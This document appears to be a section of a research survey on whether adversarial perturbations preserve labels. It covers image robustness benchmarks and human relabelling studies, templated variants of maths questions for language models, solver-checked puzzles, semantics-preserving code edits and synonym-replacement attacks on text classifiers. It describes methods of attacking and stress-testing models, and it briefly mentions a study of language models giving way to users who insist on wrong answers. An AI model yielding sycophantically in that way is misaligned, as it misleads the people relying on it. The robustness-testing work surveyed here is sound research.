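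*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys 186 adversarially trained models and lists the usual budgets. Under the maximum-change norm, the budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet (which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes). Under the Euclidean norm, the budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5.

The two norms allow quite different changes. A maximum change of 8/255 lets the attacker change each of the 3,072 numbers by 8 levels out of 255, for a total Euclidean distance of 1.74. A Euclidean limit of 0.5 allows only about 2.3 levels per number if the attacker spreads the change evenly, but it also allows a change of 127 levels to a single number.

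Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model classifies correctly under every permitted change. Researchers estimate it with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) that this estimate is only an upper bound.

The best known robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 73.71%, according to the leaderboard RobustBench. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues presented the model in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first. A rival, MeanSparse, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack lowered this to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, the best figure on RobustBench is 42.66%. An ordinary CIFAR-10 model classifies 94.78% of unaltered pictures correctly, but 0% under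 attack.

The record model fails on the other 26.29% of the test pictures. Some of these failures may be correct answers to pictures whose true class the attack changed.

### A class boundary inside the budget

The usual rule, that a changed picture keeps its original label, gives correct labels only if no test picture is within the perturbation budget of a true class boundary. Measuring the distance between pictures cannot show this, because the boundary depends on what the pictures mean.

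Suppose a picture has two grey pixels, and its class is "left" if the left pixel is brighter and "right" if the right one is. The seed has brightness (0.52, 0.48), so its class is "left". With a maximum-change budget of 0.03, the permitted pictures include (0.49, 0.51), whose class is "right". The usual rule gives this picture the seed's label, "left", so a perfect classifier fails the test and one that ignores the change passes.

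The same budget is safe for the seed (0.7, 0.3) because the boundary is 0.2 away. The rule is wrong only for seeds whose two pixels differ by less than 0.06. Anyone can calculate this because "left" and "right" have exact definitions, unlike "cat" and "dog".

A smaller budget would make the labels more reliable, but it would also exclude large changes that clearly keep the class, such as the change from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4). Tramèr and colleagues give an example from ImageNet. They replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, and separately added imperceptible random noise to the original. Both changes had a Euclidean size of 19, which is much larger than the usual budgets. A good classifier should keep its label when the noise is added and change it when the pineapple replaces the bird, but no budget based on Euclidean size can include one change and exclude the other.

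A better measure of distance could in principle solve this problem if it placed every picture closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. With such a measure, a classifier would need only one labelled example of each class and could give every new picture the class of the nearest example.

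### How far apart the classes lie

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how close pictures of different classes come to each other in four datasets, including MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (some of ImageNet's classes). They found the nearest picture of another class for every training and test picture, using the maximum-change norm.

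| Dataset | Smallest distance between two training pictures | Smallest distance from a test picture to a training picture | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |

The exceptions in SVHN were one picture that appeared twice with different labels and another that was very noisy, and the figure of 0.094 excludes both. In Restricted ImageNet, the exceptions were three pairs of duplicates and two noisy pictures.

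All the distances in the table are more than twice the budget, so no picture can be within the budget of two pictures with different labels, and the rule never gives one picture two labels. Yang and colleagues also prove that, with this separation, a classifier can satisfy the rule everywhere. If pictures of different classes are always at least 2r apart and an attacker moves a picture by at most r, the changed picture is at most r from its own class and at least r from every other class. A classifier that chooses the nearest class therefore keeps the original label, except perhaps in an exact tie. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that accuracy and robustness need not conflict.

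With larger budgets, the rule can give one picture two different labels. Some researchers use a budget of 0.4 for MNIST, but two of its training digits with different labels are only 0.737 apart. The picture halfway between them is less than 0.37 from each, so the rule gives it both labels. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey.

Even when the rule is consistent, its labels may be wrong. Suppose a dataset of two-pixel pictures contains only (0.52, 0.48) and (0.2, 0.8). They are 0.32 apart, more than ten times the budget of 0.03, but the class boundary is only 0.02 from the first picture. The distance between the two pictures depends on which pictures someone collected, but an attacker can also produce the pictures in between.

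Two pictures can also be far apart under the maximum-change norm and still show the same thing. Moving a dark outline by one pixel against a bright background changes some pixel values by almost the full range. A distance of 0.212 between a picture of a cat and one of a dog is therefore weak evidence about where people would stop seeing a cat.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, not everything the classes could contain. They point out that standard datasets are clean and mostly lack dogs that look like cats. The absence of such pictures is a good reason to expect accurate labels on test pictures, but a weaker reason to expect them on attacked ones, because an attack searches for the pictures that a dataset leaves out.

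### Digits that people read differently

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether small changes can alter the class that people see. Their program took a handwritten digit, slightly rotated or shifted training digits of other classes, and picked the most similar one. It then changed the original towards that digit, within set limits. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limits.

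Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people who saw the altered digit agreed on a new class.

| Change | Share of digits that people read as a new class |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, by program | 21% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, by hand | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, by program | 37% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, by hand | 88% |
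| Any change to a few pixels, by program | 55% |

In the last row, the program limited how many pixels changed but not how much each one changed. The successful attacks changed about 26 pixels on average. All of the people agreed on 98 out of 100 unaltered digits.

The classifier with a proof of stability, described earlier, kept the original label for 96% of the digits that the program had altered by up to 0.4. It agreed with people on only 63% of them in the paper's detailed results, though the introduction gives 60%. The proof covers the stability of the output but not its correctness.

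Robust models did worse than ordinary ones on the digits that people read differently after the change. With changes of up to 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people on 33% of these digits, and a network adversarially trained with that budget agreed on none. The Binary-ABS model has a robust accuracy of 60% at a budget of 0.4 by the usual test, but it agreed with people on only 8% of the digits whose class had changed, against 51% for the undefended network. These percentages are rough because they come from only part of a set of 100 digits, but Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks with a range of budgets, and agreement with people fell as the budget rose.

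They use an artificial task to explain how such a model can do well on ordinary tests. Slightly simplified, each input has one feature that defines its class, equal to +½ or −½, and another that equals +1 or −1. The second feature matches the class only 50.5% of the time in general, but 99% of the time in a tidied dataset. A model that uses only the second feature is right on 99% of the dataset, and no change smaller than 1 can alter its answer. But a change of slightly more than ½ to the first feature reverses the true class without changing the model's answer.

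MNIST may contain similar shortcuts. Tramèr and colleagues mention the number of bright pixels, which has little to do with whether a digit is an 8 but predicts it fairly well in this dataset. Training on rotated and shifted digits made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

It is hard to say how far these results apply to photographs. A change of 0.4 is 102 levels out of 255, and researchers use such large budgets for MNIST because its digits are almost purely black and white. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work that made smaller changes to photographs. On CIFAR-10, changes of 32/255 could turn one class into another, and changes of 25/255 reliably misled people. On ImageNet, where "shower curtain" is one of the classes, a change of 16/255 was enough to make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain.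 All three changes are at least twice the CIFAR-10 budget.

Much larger changes can make a photograph unrecognisable without altering a model's answer. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), a CIFAR-10 model kept its correct answer on every picture after such changes, while a separate network that stood in for human viewers recognised only about 49%. In a pilot, five people also did worse than the model. Adversarial training did not make the attack less successful.

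### Relabelling the record model's failures

Bartoldson and colleagues looked for wrong labels at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. AutoAttack made their record-setting model fail on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the team and OpenAI's GPT-4 classified the attacked versions of these pictures and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then classified the unaltered versions.

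On average, the three people chose the original class for about 64% of the attacked pictures, and GPT-4 chose it for 44%. The people's accuracy was 25% lower than on the unaltered versions, and each person's fell by at least 21%.

The team counted an attacked picture as valid if at least two of the four labellers chose the original class, or if one labeller did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid pictures. In 39% of these, most labellers made the same mistake as the model, often because the attack had produced a clear picture of something else. The remaining pictures showed no clear object.

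| | All 10,000 pictures | The 9,273 valid pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Record model | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person (estimated) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

Invalid pictures therefore account for 28% of the model's recorded failures. Without them, the model still fails on about one picture in five, while people fail on fewer than one in 25. Wrong labels make the model look worse than it is, but explain only a small part of the gap between the model and people.

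The estimates for people are probably too high because they assume that people would correctly classify all 7,371 attacked pictures that the model got right, which nobody checked. Some of these pictures may also be invalid. If an attack turned a horse into a deer and the model still answered "horse", the benchmark would count that answer as correct.

The attack may not have caused all 727 invalid pictures. The model gets 632 test pictures wrong without an attack, and the labellers also made mistakes on unaltered versions, so some pictures may have been unclear before the attack. Three team members are also a very small sample, as Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge. They published some of the pictures as an online quiz so that others could add their answers.

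They also estimated how robust accuracy grows with larger models and more training data. Their formulas imply that it will level off at about 90%, close to their estimate for people. They suggest that invalid pictures cause both limits. This is plausible, but the 90% prediction extends far beyond any model they trained. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024.

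The share of invalid pictures depends on which model the attacker targets. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a finding by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo that attacks on robust networks mislead people more often than attacks on ordinary ones. An ordinary network fails after a faint change that means nothing to people, while a network that relies on the same features as people may fail only when those features change. Wrong labels therefore make up a larger share of recorded failures as models improve, and would make up all of them if a model agreed with people about every picture.

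No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated this relabelling with more people. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a lecture at which the audience saw two attacked pictures, chose from a short list of classes, and consistently picked the model's wrong answer. This shows that the effect can occur in another setting, but two selected pictures are not enough to estimate how often it occurs.

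### Noticing a change and seeing another class

A change that nobody can notice should hardly ever alter what people see in a picture, but the usual budgets allow changes that people can notice. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a survey in which 330 people judged whether someone had altered photographs of birds. Each person saw ten photographs in five versions, one unaltered and four attacked with budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. People did poorly at the two smallest budgets but spotted most of the attacked pictures at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255.

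The survey made the changes easier to notice than they would normally be. People saw examples of altered pictures beforehand and could compare several versions of the same photograph. The photographs were also 224 × 224 pixels, much larger than those in CIFAR-10.

*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) used a standard measure of how different two pictures look, with higher scores for more visible differences. Attacks at 8/255 scored 0.067 on average, close to the 0.074 for cropping a picture by two pixels and resizing it. Saving a picture as a high-quality JPEG scored 0.006. The study therefore calls the changes small and makes "no claim of invisibility".

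A visible change to an image usually doesn't change its correct class, since a sparrow covered in faint speckles is still a sparrow. The survey shows that people can often see changes of 8/255, but it does not show that these changes make the labels wrong. To test whether the labels are still correct, studies must ask people what they see in the changed images.

Even unnoticeable changes don't always preserve the correct label. A long series of them could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, so people's answers would have to change somewhere along the way. Around that point, people would disagree or hesitate, and the picture would have no definite label. This problem doesn't arise with formulas, because each has one correct answer, however close it is to a formula with the opposite answer.

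### Robust models and human judgement

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether four of the most robust ImageNet models divide pictures into classes roughly as people do. The best of them has a robust accuracy of 62.3% at 4/255, measured on 1,000 pictures.

They used an image generator to search for pictures that two models confidently put in different classes, rather than making small changes to photographs. They produced 1,008 such pictures from eight classes, including lion, race car and container ship. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten people judging each picture.

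On pictures designed to make two models disagree, each of the four models matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The two models always give opposite answers, so exactly one of them matches each person's choice, and the average has to be 50%. The scores therefore show only that none of the models was clearly closer to people than the others, not that the models were guessing.

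The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so most of the pictures did not look ambiguous to people. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust models that were not used to make the pictures. On average, these models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were unusually difficult for robust models, so agreement on ordinary photographs is probably higher. Still, a high robustness score for small pixel changes does not mean that a model shares people's idea of a class.

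### Why image researchers keep the rule

When the allowed pixel changes are small enough, there is little doubt that most labels stay correct. In the study that included the bird survey, an ordinary network classified 73.72% of unaltered bird photographs correctly, but only 0.15% after changes of 1/255. People could rarely detect these changes, so it is very unlikely that the network failed because the correct labels had changed.

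Salvatore and colleagues explain networks' sensitivity to small pixel changes without relying on wrong labels. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was more than 90% confident that it belonged to a given class. The results still looked like noise to people. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the pictures it confidently assigns to a class vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of a class vary in only about 20. The set of pictures the network classifies as cats thus extends in so many directions that almost any photograph is close to it. Even the most robust networks they tested assign a great many pictures to classes where people would say they don't belong.

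At 8/255, the original label still seems to be correct for most altered CIFAR-10 pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues found that invalid pictures made up 7.27% of the test set, although they examined only the model's failures. A smaller budget would make the labels more reliable but the test much easier. One of the models in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) has a robust accuracy of 72.03% at 8/255 and 91.74% at 2/255, close to its 95.13% on unaltered pictures. Most of its failures at 8/255 therefore require changes large enough to put some labels in doubt.

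Researchers also have no exact definition of "cat" to start a proof from. The proofs for formulas and tours rely on the definitions of a satisfying assignment and of a tour's length. A photograph is labelled "cat" because people see a cat in it, and nobody has turned that judgement into a definition that a program can check.

The alternative is to ask people, which is too slow and expensive to do at every step of an attack, so researchers can only ask about the finished pictures. This has the same drawback as running an exact solver only on the last formula of an attack. By then, the attack may have used its steps to change a picture of a horse into one that people see as a deer.

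Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing invalid pictures from the benchmark. That would help with their own model, but an attack on another model changes the pictures differently and could make other ones invalid, so someone would have to repeat the labelling for each new model.

Geisler and colleagues contrast their sound perturbation models with this reliance on imperceptible changes. The table sets out the main differences.

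| | Sound perturbations | Imperceptible perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the label | A proof based on the seed's known answer | The original picture's label, which researchers presume still applies |
| Meaning of the budget | How far the test may move from the training data | How far the picture may change before its label becomes doubtful |
| Effect of a large budget | The label stays correct, but the instance may be unlike the training data | The picture may show another class or nothing recognisable |
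| Does small mean safe? | No, because deleting one literal can reverse the answer, so a proof must cover every permitted edit | Usually, but nobody can prove it for a given picture |
| What a failure shows | The model's answer is wrong | The model's answer differs from the original label, which is usually a mistake |

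## Known-answer edits in tests of language models and code

When researchers test a language model on sums or on predicting a program's output, they can sometimes prove what the correct answer is after an edit, because these tasks have exact definitions. The tone of a film review has no exact definition, so a tester who replaces words in a review can only assume that its label is still correct.

### Recomputing the answer from a template

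GSM8K is a widely used set of school mathematics questions. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of them into templates. A template replaces the names and numbers in a question with variables, lists the values each variable may take, and gives a formula for the answer. One template, which Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, use as an example, asks how long a cook needs to peel and sauté some shrimps. If she peels p shrimps a minute, sautés s of them in t minutes and has n in all, the answer is

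n/p + (n/s) × t.

For p = 6, s = 30, t = 10 and n = 90, peeling takes 15 minutes and cooking takes 30, for a total of 45. The permitted values define G, and the formula is h. Someone has to solve the template only once, because the formula then gives the answer to every variant.

The template also requires that p and s both divide n exactly. Without this condition, a variant could ask about 100 shrimps cooked in batches of 30. The formula would give a cooking time of 33⅓ minutes, but the cook would need four batches, or 40 minutes if every batch takes ten minutes. Even with this condition, the formula assumes that the cook finishes peeling before she starts to cook, which the question does not state.

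Mirzadeh and colleagues read ten variants of each template and reviewed every question that fewer than two models answered correctly. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the variants than on the original questions. The researchers suggested that the models were imitating solutions from their training data instead of reasoning.

Later work weakened that conclusion. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after accounting for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight.

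*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) points out that one published template cannot reproduce its original question, which is about 62 toys, because it draws the total from between 100 and 500. Judging by how often the model Phi-3.5-mini makes mistakes in addition, it should get all three calculations right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with smaller ones. This gap of 4.5 percentage points is close to the model's whole drop of 5.9 points, although it comes from a single template. Larger numbers make a question harder without making its label wrong, so the model's errors are real, but they may be caused by its arithmetic.

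Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, repaired the templates and extended them to 15 languages. They tested open models such as Qwen, Gemma and OLMo on the original questions and on 20 variants of each. Across 705 combinations of model and language, accuracy was 3.14 points lower on the variants. The gap was 5.5 points in Russian and 1.7 in English, which was within the margin of error.

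Their automated tests confirm that every template can reproduce its original question. They also reviewed each template on which Claude Opus 4.8 made a mistake. One question asked how much more likely a die is to show a number above 3 than to show two even numbers in a row. The probabilities are 50% and 25%, so "twice as likely" and "25 percentage points" are both reasonable answers. The team changed the question to ask for percentage points. This kind of review finds a fault only when the model's answer differs from the reference answer, so it misses an ambiguous question if the model interprets it the way its writer did.

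### Searching for the worst variant

Random sampling can miss the variants that are hardest for a model. Mondorf and colleagues therefore searched among the permitted values, much as Geisler and colleagues searched among permitted edits to a formula. Their search changes one variable at a time and keeps the variants on which the model's internal activity differs most from its activity on variants it answered correctly. The problem's own formula gives the correct answer to every variant the search can reach.

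Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy was 17.6% lower on the variants that the search explored than on the original questions, and 9.7% lower on the same number of random variants. For the much larger Qwen-2.5-72B, the drops were 9.0% and 2.2%. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell by only 2.3% even on the search's variants.

Hard variants were also useful for training. Mondorf and colleagues took variants that Llama-3.1-8B had answered incorrectly and divided them into three groups by difficulty. Training on the hardest group raised accuracy on templates not used in training from 69.3% to 83.0%, compared with 72.9% for the easiest group.

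### How the newest models do

All the models in that search date from 2024, and the newest models are much more consistent. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 recent models on groups of four questions that are easy for people. Each group has a seed question and three variants with different names, order or layout. People wrote the questions and answers, so the labels depend on human checking rather than a formula.

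The main score estimates how often a model would answer all four questions correctly on four attempts each, or 16 correct answers in all. A model that makes independent errors on 1% of its attempts would score only 85%. On mathematical and rule-following tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3%, Gemini 4 Carbon 97.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 83.3%.

Seeds and variants were about equally hard for the best models. Kelly and colleagues wrote new seeds, so this result does not rule out memorisation of older benchmarks. Individual variants could still be far harder than the rest of their group. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. The models answered that variant wrongly in 78 of 108 attempts, but gave only 11 wrong answers on the other three questions combined. Reviewers had found the group's wording clear, so the variant is probably harder but fair.

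### When the reference answer is wrong

An edit can change the calculation as well as the numbers. *GSM-Plus*, another set of altered GSM8K questions, includes many such edits, and *GSM-SEM* (2026) notes that these need new answers. The old answer stays correct only if the edit does not affect it.

Mirzadeh and colleagues added remarks to problems that were supposed to be irrelevant, such as a comment on the size of some fruit, and so should have left the correct answers unchanged. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. They did not release these questions, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a new test from March 2026 with 945 remarks written by Claude Opus 4.6. The full set produced similar drops, but GPT-5.5 checked the remarks and judged only 117 of them irrelevant. One rejected remark reclassified three of a basketball player's three-point shots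 as two-pointers, which could well change the total. On the 117 questions that remained, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between zero and two points, too little to distinguish from chance.

This is good evidence that ambiguity caused much of the original drop, but the filter may also have made the test too easy. A second check, by Claude Opus, accepted 36% of the remarks, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%, but the drops were again indistinguishable from zero. Human judges would be a better control because both checkers were language models. An irrelevant remark that misleads language models could also mislead the checker, which would then remove it as ambiguous.

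Another set of remarks also had much less effect on most models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the same 100 seeds and found that only one of the models it tested, GPT-4o-mini, collapsed when the questions included distracting context.

The formula itself can also be faulty. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) present a template for an olympiad problem about a triangle. The answer is m + n, where m/n is the length of a certain segment in lowest terms. Their program computes the length as a decimal, then finds the nearest fraction with a denominator below 1,000. This works for the original triangle, where the length is 702/49 and the answer is 751.

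A counterexample, not from their paper, is the triangle with BC = 9, CA = 10 and AB = 4, which meets the template's conditions. The segment has length 5589/2821, so the correct answer is 8,410. The program cannot try the denominator 2,821, so it approximates the length as 949/479 and returns 1,428. A model that solved this variant correctly would be marked wrong. Using exact fractions would avoid the error, and reviewing the variants that strong models get wrong would probably reveal it.

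Human-written variants need careful checking too. Kelly and colleagues removed 115 of 251 groups in their final audit because of ambiguous wording, wrong answers, grading problems or variants that changed the task. They had kept only questions that at least one model failed. This selection raised the share of faulty questions, because even a perfect model would be marked wrong on a question whose reference answer is wrong.

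Seed labels can also be wrong from the start, as with the matrix-multiplication formulas described earlier. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult benchmark for language models. The reference answers to 16 of them were incorrect or physically impossible.

### Logic puzzles that a solver can check

An exact solver can label each changed version of a small puzzle almost instantly, so no formula is needed. Suppose three houses in a row are red, green and blue. The red house is immediately left of the green one, and the blue house is somewhere to the left of the red one. The only possible order is blue, red, green. If the tester changes the second clue to say that the blue house is next to the green one, the only possible order is red, green, blue. If the tester deletes the second clue, both orders are possible,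 and the question "What colour is the first house?" has no single answer.

A tester therefore has to check that the answer is correct and that it is the only one. Five houses with five attributes can be arranged in about 25 billion ways, but a solver can use the clues to discard most of them in large groups.

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) uses puzzles of this kind to study whether language models give way when a user insists on a wrong answer. The generator starts from a random arrangement and adds true clues until only that arrangement fits, then deletes every clue that is not needed to keep the solution unique. For each of the study's 12 pairs of puzzles, two independently written solvers confirmed that the clues have exactly one solution, that the reference answer fits it and that the user's answer does not. One solver was written for these grids, and the other translates the clues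 into SAT. An error in one would go unnoticed only if the other had it too.

*SATBench* (2025) uses a solver to label SAT formulas but presents them to the model as stories, which can introduce conditions that the formulas lack. For example, if a stands for "Ann spends Monday in Paris" and b for "Ann spends Monday in Rome", the formula (a) ∧ (b) is satisfiable, but a sensible reader would call the story impossible. The benchmark therefore instructs the model to treat all variables as independent and to take constraints only from the listed conditions. With such instructions, the edits described earlier for formulas could also produce new story puzzles whose answers are known without running a solver.

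### Changing code without changing what it does

No solver can do the same job for arbitrary programs, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it finishes. An algorithm that could always tell whether two programs behave alike could find out whether any program P finishes, by comparing a program that runs P silently and then prints 1 with one that prints 1 immediately. These two behave alike exactly when P finishes.

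Running two programs on many inputs can reveal a difference in behaviour but generally cannot prove there is none. Testers therefore limit G to edits that cannot change a program's behaviour, and h returns the original answer. According to the review *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025), 86.5% of studies rename variables or other identifiers, and 64.5% insert dead code, which never runs or has no effect.

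These edits are safe only under certain conditions. If a program contains the line `total = total + n`, renaming `n` to `total` merges two variables and changes the result. Inserted code must not alter any value that the program uses later. Swapping the two sides of an "and" can also be unsafe. In Python, `x != 0 and 10 / x > 1` is false when `x` is zero, but `10 / x > 1 and x != 0` causes a division-by-zero error.

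*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) gives examples of such edits. Some rename the most frequently used variable to "VAR_0", a random string, or a name that a language model suggests. Another copies nearby statements into a dummy loop or condition. A tester can check mechanically that a new name is unused and that the copied statements never run.

Some edits that researchers describe as meaning-preserving are not. *HEJ-Robust* (2026), a test of programs that repair faulty Java code, uses eight "semantics-preserving" edits. One adds a line that prints the word "log", which changes the program's output, although a test that checks only returned values would not detect the change. Another wraps code in a block that catches errors, which preserves the program's behavior only if the block does not hide an error that the original program would have reported.

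*Capture the Flags* (2026) applies code edits to security exercises in which a model has to break into a program. The method of attack that solved the original exercise also solves the edited ones. This provides an additional check, because a tester can run the attack to confirm that an edited exercise has a solution, just as a satisfying assignment shows that a formula has one.

*Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) measures the effect of such edits on two models that read hardware designs and write statements about how the circuit should behave. One edit renames identifiers, and another adds parentheses that don't change the logic.

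| | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy after renaming | −1.0 points | +9.8 points |
| Correct results that renaming made wrong | 10.2% | 19.5% |
| Correct results that parentheses made wrong | 21.8% | 27.0% |

Average accuracy can hide these losses. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 results right, and renaming makes 10 of those wrong but 20 of the others right. Accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, even though a fifth of the originally correct results are now wrong.

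Renaming a variable can make code harder to understand if the old name described its purpose, or easier if the old name was misleading. Adding parentheses does not remove such information, so the failures it causes are more surprising. The experiment does not show whether these failures come from how the models split text into pieces, from habits learned in training or from something else.

Both models are small and date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about the newest models. Earlier findings were also mixed. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) cites work in which renaming and similar edits made models less reliable, and other work in which models trained to fill in missing code still predicted well after such edits.

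### Replacing words and hoping the meaning survives

Attacks on text classifiers often replace words with apparent synonyms and keep the original label. But "funny" can mean "amusing" or "strange", so replacing "a funny comedy" with "a strange comedy" may turn praise into criticism. No rule guarantees that these replacements preserve meaning, as one does for renaming variables in code.

The benchmark paper *Adversarial GLUE* (2021) collects attacked sentences from five language tasks. It reports that about 90% of the examples from existing attack programs either changed the meaning or misled human annotators too, so the examples were filtered before being included. It also notes that people can control the quality of hand-written examples much better, but can produce far fewer.

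In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), crowdworkers judged word replacements from several attack methods used on BERT, a 2018 language model. For each method, they judged 100 replacements without context and another 100 with the surrounding words visible. In both cases, and for every method, they tended to disagree that the new word kept the meaning. From these judgements, the researchers estimated that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve the meaning.

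However, a change in meaning does not always change the label. A review that calls a film "enjoyable" instead of "brilliant" is still positive. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) asked volunteers to label attacked texts, 200 from each of two datasets. Their labels matched the original ones for 77% of news articles and 84% of sentence pairs, where the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from the other. The edits may not account for all the disagreements, because the volunteers might also have disagreed with some labels before the attack.

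In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), five people labelled each of 100 film reviews before and after an attack, and the accuracy of the majority label was only 2% lower on the attacked versions. A long review contains many clues to its tone, so a few poor word substitutions may matter less than in a single sentence.

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people wrote such attacks themselves by replacing words, and changed a classifier's answer in about half of cases. This took them 10.9 queries to the model on average, while some attack programs take thousands. Their sentences were no more natural or grammatical than those of the programs, so others still need to check the label even when a person chooses the words.
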